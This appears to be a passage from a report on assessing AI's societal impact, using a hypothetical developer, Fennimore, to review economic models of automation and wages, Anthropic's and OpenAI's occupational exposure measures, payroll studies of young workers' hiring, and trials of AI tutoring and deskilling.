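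The tasks are complements, which means that more of one can't easily make up for too little of another. An audit needs someone to check the invoices and someone to question the client, and checking the invoices a thousand times doesn't replace the questions. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, and suitable units, total output is

1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

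where *a* is the share of tasks that are automated, *K* is the amount of capital (machines, in this case) and *L* is the number of workers. This holds until *a* reaches K/(K + L). After that, workers are no scarcer than machines, and output is simply K + L. The table applies the formula to an invented economy with four units of capital per worker.

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
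|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Automation raises wages by putting idle machines to work, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger at the beginning, so wages more than double. By the time 80% of tasks are automated, so few need people that a worker earns only what a machine would for the same work.

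In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, which assumes more capital and stronger complementarity, wages rise until about 80% of tasks are automated and then fall by about 85%. A developer that monitored wages every year would see them rise until shortly before the collapse, and a forecast that extended this trend would be badly wrong.

The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In practice, automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, which makes workers scarcer again relative to machines and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and investment. Suppose some tasks always remain for people, but their share shrinks by a constant percentage each year. Under the paper's formulas and parameter values, if the share shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow,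 but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, investment can't keep up and wages collapse.

The paper simulates four scenarios:

- Business as usual: tasks have no maximum difficulty, and the share that needs people shrinks by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in step.
- Baseline AGI: tasks have a maximum difficulty, which machines reach in 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything.
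- Aggressive AGI: machines reach the maximum in 5 years, and wages collapse after about 3.
- A bout of automation: AI takes over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9, once investment has caught up.

In both AGI scenarios, output growth settles at 18% a year. Wages stay above zero, equal to the return on machines, but output keeps growing, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

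Wages collapse in the AGI scenarios because of the assumption that human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh consider this assumption because the brain's computing capacity is finite. But they also point out that society may reserve some jobs for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, even when machines could do them. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. So the assumption that matters most for wages is partly a guess about which jobs laws and people's preferences will reserve for humans.

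The 18% comes instead from the model's formula for long-run growth, which is the yearly return on capital minus depreciation and people's impatience to consume, all divided by a number for their caution about risk. The paper uses 50%, 10%, 4% and 2, which gives 18%. With a return of 30%, growth would be 8%. The figure therefore depends on how productive machines are at making more machines, and the simulation provides no evidence about that.

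If production in the model also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario and fall to the machine level by year 25. If machines speed up research as well as production, everyone's earnings rise, including workers'.

### GATE and the feedback from growth to AI

Korinek and Suh's threshold rises at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a model in which economic growth funds further automation. Investment buys chips, and research makes both chips and software more efficient. Part of the resulting computing power trains larger models, which can do more kinds of task. The rest runs copies of these models as "digital workers". These workers add to output, and some of the extra output is invested in more computing power.

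Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in their model's default run can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. They then added three factors that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much automation is possible, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

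GATE also treats tasks as complements, so these numbers already account for bottlenecks. They come mainly from how much faster an economy can add digital workers than human ones. They also depend on two strong assumptions that Epoch AI states openly. The first is that any task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation. The second is that software alone can replace people in every task, although physical work would probably need robots.

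Some of the results are clearly wrong. In the default run, the economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The run also puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. They can't tell which assumption is mainly responsible for these results. Adding constraints until the results look sensible wouldn't identify it, because, as they say, that might just force the model to give the desired result.

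Potlogea and Ho still think confident scepticism about very fast growth is hard to defend, because growth speeds up under most of the settings they tried. But the runs all share the same structure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems and can't show whether software will be able to do a plumber's job. On the other hand, GATE leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, and including it would make growth faster. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as future work.

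GATE has no wages or prices, so it couldn't be used for the page on pay in Fennimore's assessment. It also assumes one of two extremes for displaced workers, where either they all move smoothly to other tasks or they all leave work for good.

### If a few tasks stay human

Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), work by Jones and Tonetti shows that automation can cause explosive growth only if it removes all of them. The paper argues that verification will be the last weak link. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, would prevent runaway growth.

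That would still leave room for an enormous increase. In the output formula above, even unlimited machines can't raise output per worker beyond 1/(1 − a)² times its original level. This ceiling is 4 times with half of all tasks automated, 100 times with 90% automated, and 10,000 times with 99% automated. If tasks have to be combined in fixed proportions, the ceilings are 2, 10 and 100 times.

All of these figures assume that displaced workers can move into the tasks that remain. If they can't, and tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automating 99% of tasks adds nothing to output. So if Fennimore claims that some accounting tasks will always need people, it would also have to say which tasks these are, what share of the work they make up, and whether a former bookkeeper could do them. If the main remaining task is signing an audit opinion, the forecast for auditors' pay depends on a law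 that a legislature could change.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers what happens when human thinking is no longer essential to production. Physical capital becomes the bottleneck, growth probably accelerates, and the share of income that people earn from their thinking falls towards zero. Whether most people become richer or poorer depends on who owns the machines, or on how governments tax and share the proceeds.

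None of these models can determine which tasks people will still do. Usage-based measures of exposure and economists' forecasts can inform the modeller's answer, but the modeller has to assume one before running the model. A model can, however, show that two beliefs are inconsistent. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, a developer couldn't consistently forecast both that machines will do every task and that wages will keep pace with output.

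Anthropic cites Acemoglu's paper and Korinek and Suh's as examples of how widely the models differ, but doesn't choose between them. It has one set of policy proposals for unemployment of around 5%, another for around 10%, and a third for more severe disruption. This is a reasonable way to prepare governments, but Anthropic doesn't say which of the three scenarios it expects.

### Choosing what to build

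Developers can also influence the outcome by choosing what to build. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) show that how good an innovation is for workers depends on whether it makes labour more useful or replaces it, how well paid the affected workers already are, and how much of the product's cost is labour. They studied the same question in an early draft (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2020), and the new version also examines the limits of steering.

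They find that steering technology helps most where safety nets work badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering first increase, then decline past a critical point, and the best policy shifts towards redistributing income. By then, innovators should aim more at improving human well-being than at making workers more productive.

In Fennimore's assessment, this would belong in the part that compares alternatives. An assistant that helps poorly paid bookkeepers do harder work would score better on these tests than a system that replaces them. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests that governments could require applicants for public research funding to assess how their projects would affect different types of workers. This would be a small impact assessment at the start of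 a project.

But a general-purpose model can be both kinds of product. One accountancy firm might use it to train junior accountants, and another might use it instead of hiring them. A developer can influence that choice through its prices and product design, but can't control it.

### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can already rerun some of these models. Korinek and Suh list the parameter values common to all their simulations in a table of eight rows. Epoch AI offers an interactive version of GATE and explains its default settings. To rerun Fennimore's model, an outsider would need at least:

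- the list of tasks, each one's share of wages or output, and the AI system and date that the judgements about capability refer to
- the share of these tasks that employers will hand over each year, and the cost of the AI, including the cost of checking its work
- the evidence for the savings, and whether the figure measures time, cost or output per hour
- the tasks that stay human, the reason in each case (capability, law or preference), and any new tasks expected to appear
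- how easily one task can make up for another, and how quickly displaced workers can move
- the starting amounts of capital and computing power, and how fast investment and research add to them
- how much more customers buy when prices fall, and who receives the income from the machines
- the baseline, including what rival developers do in it
- the code, the reason for each default value, and the results of any runs that Fennimore rejected as implausible

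The published models are of little use for estimating the baseline. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation advances at a set rate whoever does the research. In GATE, a single planner decides investment for the whole economy, rather than competing AI companies. To estimate its own effect, Fennimore would have to run its model twice, with and without its product. If rivals would have released something equally good six months later, Fennimore's main effect is to bring the changes forward by six months. That could still matter to workers, because investment would have less time to catch up with automation.

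## What usage data and employment records show

AI developers have the most direct evidence of how much work people delegate to AI, because their systems record what people ask their models to do. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine these records with public labour statistics to rate how exposed hundreds of occupations are to AI. Outside researchers have looked for effects on employment in payroll records and household surveys. The most consistent sign so far is weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, but researchers disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

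### How conversations become job statistics

Both companies measure use by classifying requests, so they don't need to know what their users do for a living. Anthropic (2026) uses the company's own model, Claude, to answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user wanted help with work, study or private life. The researchers also match requests to tasks in O*NET, a US database that breaks several hundred occupations down into tasks. They then add up the tasks to get a figure for each occupation, which they can compare with official employment data for that occupation.

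When someone asks Claude to reconcile a bank statement, this method counts the request as bookkeeping, whether the person is a bookkeeper or a florist. According to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, 43.5% of work messages about a particular occupation's tasks come from people in a different occupation. So if bookkeeping requests double, bookkeepers may be getting more done, or their customers may have stopped needing them.

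### Anthropic's observed exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic published its measure of observed exposure, which has four steps:

1. Start with theoretical exposure, using ratings from a 2023 study. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.
2. Keep the tasks that a model could speed up in theory and that also appear often enough in work-related use of Claude.
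3. Give automated use full weight and assisted use half. Use is automated if Claude does the task with little human input, and assisted if a person works through it with Claude.
4. Average the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the share of working time they take up.

Suppose bookkeepers spend 40% of their time entering transactions, which Claude now does automatically, and 20% investigating discrepancies with Claude's help. They rarely use Claude for the remaining 40%. Their observed exposure would be 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%. The half weight is a judgement, since nobody has shown that assisted use affects jobs half as much as automated use. Raising that weight from zero to one would raise the score from 40% to 60%.

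Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical jobs, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's observed use covers 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and data-entry keyers have 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have none. For example, the theoretical ratings count authorising a drug refill as a task a model could speed up, but Anthropic hasn't seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software or the need for human checks could all explain such gaps.

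A task counts as covered once enough requests for it appear, even if most people in the occupation never use Claude, so 75% coverage doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of all programming.

Anthropic also compared its measure with official US employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected job growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, while theoretical exposure alone showed no such relationship. This is weak support because it shows only that two sets of expectations agree. Anthropic notes that past official projections have been little better than extending existing trends.

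### What the unemployment test could detect

To check whether exposed workers are losing their jobs, Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey that asks unemployed people about their last job. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the unemployment rate had risen slightly more for the most exposed quarter of workers than for the 30% with no exposure, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

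By Anthropic's rough estimate, the test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. The exposed group's unemployment rate was about 3%, so a doubling to 6%, like the one in the 2007–2009 recession, should be obvious, but an increase to 3.5% could easily go unnoticed. The United States has roughly 150 million jobs, so a quarter of its workers is about 38 million people, and 1% of that is nearly 400,000. The 40,000 trainee posts in the Fennimore example would change the rate by about a tenth of a point. There could therefore be "no clear rise in unemployment" even with job losses that a societal impact assessment should report.

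The test would also miss an effect that raised unemployment equally in both groups. And it largely misses people looking for their first job, because they have no previous occupation to record.

To study new entrants, Anthropic measured the monthly rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The rate stayed at about 2% for unexposed occupations and fell by about half a percentage point for the most exposed ones. The job-finding rate in exposed occupations, averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, was 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 saw no such fall.

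The 14% result is only just statistically significant, and Anthropic examined several outcomes and age groups, which makes one borderline result more likely to be due to chance. Young people who weren't hired may also have stayed in their old jobs, found different work or gone back to university. The published chart initially reversed the labels for the two groups, and TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected it on March 8.

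### OpenAI's jobs framework

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) examines what happens to a job after AI becomes able to do much of it. OpenAI's economists sorted about 900 US occupations using three ratings.

The first is theoretical exposure, taken from the 2023 study that Anthropic also used. The second is human necessity, meaning whether the job needs a person for physical work, for legal or professional accountability, or for a relationship, as in teaching. The third is demand response, meaning how much more people would buy if the price fell by 10%. If they would buy 15% more, the elasticity is −1.5, and lower prices could create enough extra work to protect jobs.

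Nobody has measured the last two for every occupation, so OpenAI used its own model, GPT-5.4, to rate them from job descriptions. According to an appendix, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini estimated demand. Richmond calls the demand estimates "structured approximations" and compares a few with published research. For teachers, the model's estimates range from −0.3 to −0.45, about half the size of the −0.72 found in a study of Wisconsin. Richmond still considers the estimates largely consistent with the literature.

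*The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026), a European version published in June, gives the clearest account of the sorting rule. Occupations with less than 50% exposure go into the "less immediate change" category. (The US version uses a cutoff of roughly 15 hours of highly exposed tasks in a 40-hour week.) Above the 50% cutoff, an occupation falls under "grow with AI" if projected extra demand outweighs the labour saved. Otherwise it falls under "reorganise" if it needs people, and under high automation risk if it doesn't. An occupation that doesn't strictly need people still counts as reorganising if its projected employment loss is under 0.5%, so a small change in the model's estimate can move it to another category.

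The table gives the US results. The fifth column divides observed use by theoretical exposure.

| Category | Share of US jobs | Theoretical exposure | Exposure seen in ChatGPT use | Use as a share of theoretical exposure | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% | +0.3 points |
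| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% | +0.6 points |

Richmond describes the categories as a map of where pressure may appear first and stresses that they "are not job-loss forecasts". The 18% figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI expects 18% of jobs to disappear. The other 82% aren't necessarily safe either, since Richmond expects that some of the jobs that reorganise could employ fewer people.

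The usage data don't help to separate jobs that AI may replace from jobs that it may expand, so that distinction depends almost entirely on the ratings by OpenAI's model. OpenAI treats the data as support for its categories because people use ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk jobs as in those facing less immediate change. But the high-risk jobs also have more than three times the theoretical exposure. After adjusting for exposure, use is fairly similar in all four categories and is highest in the jobs that should grow.

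The unemployment figures don't support the ranking either, since unemployment rose most in the least exposed category. This could mean that AI has had little effect so far, or that other pressures on cooks and builders have hidden its effect.

### Three occupations under both methods

Anthropic measures how far AI use has already spread through an occupation's tasks, while OpenAI estimates which way AI may push employment. OpenAI's public summary of its study, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), gives different examples for the study's categories than Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), which covered the study first.

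| Occupation | Anthropic's observed exposure | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | Second-highest of all occupations | High automation risk |
| Software developers | Computer programmers, a closely related occupation, have the highest, at 75% | "Reorganise" according to OpenAI, "grow" according to Axios |
| Teachers | Lower than in jobs that people can do entirely remotely | "Reorganise" according to OpenAI, "less immediate change" according to Axios |

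Both methods put customer service near the top, but for different reasons. Anthropic increasingly sees customer service tasks in the traffic that companies' own software sends to Claude. OpenAI's usage data come only from consumer ChatGPT accounts, so they would miss this kind of automation. OpenAI instead bases its rating on the occupation's high theoretical exposure and on the fact that the work doesn't strictly require a human. Richmond acknowledges that many customers prefer talking to a person, but the framework deliberately leaves that preference out. Including it could move the whole occupation from "high automation risk" to "reorganise".

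Heavy use of AI in an occupation doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, as software development shows. Programmers top Anthropic's list because people use Claude so much for coding. OpenAI also considers whether cheaper software would lead customers to order more of it, and its model rated demand for developers' work among the most elastic. That suggests developers belong in the "grow" category in Axios's account, but OpenAI's own summary puts them among the jobs that will reorganise.

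Teachers score lower on Anthropic's measure because AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom. OpenAI's summary puts them in the "reorganise" category because AI could do much of their preparation, but teaching itself needs a person. Neither method estimates whether schools will hire fewer teachers, which depends mostly on public budgets.

Readers also can't compare the two companies' percentages directly. Anthropic checks whether use of a task passes a threshold and gives automated use extra weight. OpenAI compares each task's share of ChatGPT use with its share of working time in the US economy. If people doubled every kind of request, OpenAI's score would stay the same because the shares wouldn't change. OpenAI plans to use the current level as a fixed base so that later versions can show growth.

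### Payroll records of young workers

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure and tracked employment by age.

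Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

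Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The Stanford group's Canaries Dashboard, which tracks the same kind of data monthly, shows large declines in employment among the youngest software developers and noticeable declines among young customer service workers. Employment has grown among older workers in both occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's published data to separate automated from assisted use. Employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10% weaker in occupations that were one standard deviation higher on automated use. Assisted use showed no such relationship, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. The study shows how outsiders can use a developer's data to test something the developer didn't.

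But these results don't prove that AI caused the decline. The pandemic may have harmed graduates' education or job prospects, and exposed occupations employ more graduates. In the primary analysis, which covers firms with records back to 2018, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. In the larger sample of firms from 2021, the adjustment reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant.

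The smaller estimate, which adjusts for education, is better if the pandemic harmed graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mostly replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, it would affect graduates first, and adjusting for education would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Researchers can't tell from the data which is true, so an honest assessment would give both figures.

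The timing is also ambiguous. The most exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic and were already declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that their relative position has fallen about 30 points since its 2020 peak. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took them below their earlier level. Higher interest rates don't seem to explain the decline, because adjusting for them barely changes the estimate. However, the Dashboard notes that with the broadest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that non-AI factors probably caused the earlier part.

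The sample has a higher share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and make no predictions.

### Why other studies disagree

Young graduates should be among the first to suffer if employers stop hiring for junior office work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined their unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when the new graduates were looking for work. The rate had not risen by a statistically significant amount from earlier summers, either on its own or relative to the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

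Fairlie and Wu used the same household survey as Anthropic, and that survey includes few people in any narrow combination of age and occupation. They also studied all recent graduates, including those in occupations with little exposure. So hiring could have fallen in a few exposed occupations without their results clearly showing it.

Economists at the Federal Reserve's regional banks have found more signs of an effect on people who are already unemployed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially for young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing their jobs faster. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's result, since Anthropic's test couldn't detect an increase of less than a percentage point.

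Job-finding has also fallen among less exposed workers. *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) examines the decline since July 2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment. The decline was steepest among people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations, but workers in exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the overall change, while workers with less exposure account for roughly half. The study measured exposure with scores from 2020, which predate today's chatbots, so it may have misclassified some occupations.

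Even studies that find weaker employment among young people differ on how it happens. The Dallas Fed attributed it mainly to fewer people moving into work from outside the labour force, rather than to unemployed people struggling to find jobs. This matters for policy because people who never start looking for work don't appear in unemployment figures or qualify for most unemployment benefits.

Comparing firms can instead suggest that AI increases employment. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes a study by the expense-management company Ramp and the data provider Revelio Labs. Firms that used AI intensively increased both their total and their early-career staff by 10–12% relative to similar firms that adopted it more slowly. But these firms may have taken customers from competitors, which then hired less. Fast-growing firms may also buy more of everything,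 including AI.

These studies fit a modest effect, concentrated among young people trying to enter certain occupations, much better than they fit either mass displacement or no effect at all. The range that Brynjolfsson and colleagues get by including and excluding education is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than their 19% headline figure.

### The labour market in late 2026

The unemployment rate can be misleading, as the newest figures show. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force. AI could lower the unemployment rate in the same way if it discouraged young people from looking for work.

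Little in the November report points directly to AI. The largest loss Rainey lists was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where exposure to AI is mostly low, and government employment also fell. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests employers may be cutting back because of high interest rates and inflation.

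Analysts at Goldman Sachs see a clearer effect in particular industries, including marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the analysts count 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023, but only about 1,200 in October 2026. Employers may blame AI too readily, and such counts leave out people who were never hired because of AI, which the payroll studies suggest is more common than layoffs.

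### What these records leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI each see only how people use their own products. A programmer may use both, and a company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own servers may send no records to any developer. Adding the developers' figures together would count some workers twice and miss others.

Surveys can fill some of the gaps. For the newest report in its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic linked usage records to survey answers from about 9,700 users. Respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than observed exposure would suggest. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. But about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Like the usage records, the survey leaves out people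 who don't use Claude.

The data also don't show which developer caused a change, since a fall in hiring of young accountants would look the same whether Fennimore or a rival had caused it. None of these sources provides direct evidence about distant years. The exposure ratings reflect models from early 2023, and OpenAI's demand estimates extend only two or three years ahead. For a forecast of accounting jobs in fifteen years, the records are mainly useful as a baseline.

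Fennimore could improve on the published studies by using its customer list, which shows when each accountancy firm bought its model. Payroll records don't contain this information. If independent researchers could confidentially match the list to payroll records, they could compare trainee hiring at early and late buyers, starting several years before the release. The comparison would still have the same problem as the Ramp study, because the firms that buy first may already have been growing. Fennimore could largely solve this by staggering the release and deciding the order of access by lottery.

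## Studies of learning, skill, judgement and relationships

A lottery for access, like the one Fennimore could hold when it releases its model, is also the most reliable way to find out how AI affects its users. If chance decides who gets the tool, people with and without it should start out alike, so any large difference between them later is probably due to the tool. Usage records can't show this because they contain only what people asked for, not what they can do without AI.

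AI can raise people's scores while they use it but lower their scores when they later work without it. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey practised maths with a textbook alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot tutor that gave hints but not answers. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with the textbook alone, and 127% higher with the tutor, according to Straight Arrow's news report *Is AI helping students learn*. The pupils then sat an exam without AI in the same 90-minute session. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, as Strömberg, Lei and Wu note in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026). Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

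### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials published in 2026 ran for much longer, in ordinary courses, and had very different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* covers maths classes in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, covers remedial maths in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers a range of courses at the University of Maryland.

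The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of about a quarter of an SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of 60% of classmates.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Use of the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | 8 weeks | 69% of pupils had at least the 12 hours that Google requested | +0.26 SD in maths |
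| Tennessee | Pupils in 18 middle schools | 2 school years | The typical pupil wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in maths |
| Maryland | 2,379 students of 30 instructors | 1 semester | About 15% of students tried it | −0.37 SD in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |

In a trial in Sierra Leone, teachers planned lessons around Google's Gemini model. They introduced the topic, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. The other classes had their usual lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the lesson format. Google itself calls the teachers' part essential. The company was testing its own product, but an outside contractor wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The estimated effect is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03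 to 0.49 standard deviations (SD). Stronger pupils gained more, and by Google's figures, a pupil who started one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

The pupils in Tennessee used Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Their gains were close to those expected from earlier studies of the website without AI, and Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test results can be explained without any effect from the AI. Most pupils rarely wrote to Khanmigo. Pupils wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

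The Maryland result looks the most alarming and is the hardest to believe. If only 15% of students opened the tutor, and the whole loss came from them, each would have lost about 2.5 SD, enough to take an average student to the bottom of the class. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues on similar grounds that readers could reasonably dismiss the finding. The tutor could have affected students who never used it, for example if instructors changed how they taught, but with only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences between them are a simpler explanation. The estimate for all courses was −0.29 SD and wasn't significant at the 5% level. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it.

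The university ran the trial to inform a decision, which is a good model for an impact assessment. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost asked for the study before deciding whether to give the tool to all 40,000 students. Few of the other studies here were done in time to affect a decision.

These trials mostly measured what happens when a school offers AI, and schools differ enormously in whether pupils then use it. Three other experiments from 2026 found that AI helped students learn, or taught them as well as human tutors did:

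- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. The assessments ruled out help from AI, and most were supervised exams on paper.
- *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones on material for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, and found equivalent gains.
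- Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those with access to ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 SD higher on an unaided test, and the gain was still there a week later.

So a chatbot without special safeguards doesn't always harm learning. In an earlier version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. In the Turkish experiment, the chatbot could solve the practice problems that pupils were supposed to learn from.

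A developer that judges learning by homework can still report a benefit that an exam without AI would not show. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which 75 students got access to AI support earlier than 78 others. Early access raised homework scores by 2.6 points. On a midterm exam without AI, the students with early access scored an estimated 2.5 points lower than the others, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

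Students may also be affected when only their teacher uses AI. One of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching found that students became less motivated and that their learning could suffer, as Barshay reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026). An assessment that covered only direct users would miss these students.

### Learning a skill at work, and losing one

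Fennimore's trainees would learn on the job, under pressure to finish. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which Anthropic supported, reports the closest experiment to their situation, conducted with programmers. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the concepts.

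Participants who had the assistant scored 17 percentage points lower than those who didn't, and they weren't significantly faster. Some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the participants without the assistant learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them alone.

Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant. Participants who had it write the code, or kept asking it to fix their errors, averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood, averaged between 65% and 86%. This suggests that AI needn't prevent people from learning, but it is weak evidence that anyone could get the higher scores by changing their habits. Only about 26 people had the assistant, so only a handful used it in each way, and the most curious programmers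 may have chosen the ways that went with higher scores.

The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged people to hand over the task. Many workplaces apply similar pressure, but a firm that gave trainees time to learn might see a smaller loss. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment measured about an hour of learning and did not test whether the programmers would have caught up in the following month.

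Deskilling is a different problem, in which people lose an ability they already had. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, but left it off on some days. In the 1,443 procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

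This is a before-and-after comparison. A trial would have compared these doctors with similar ones who carried on without AI over the same months. Without such a group, anything else that changed between autumn and winter could explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions longer-term trends, a different mix of patients and the season as possible causes. The later patients were younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Detection rates for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

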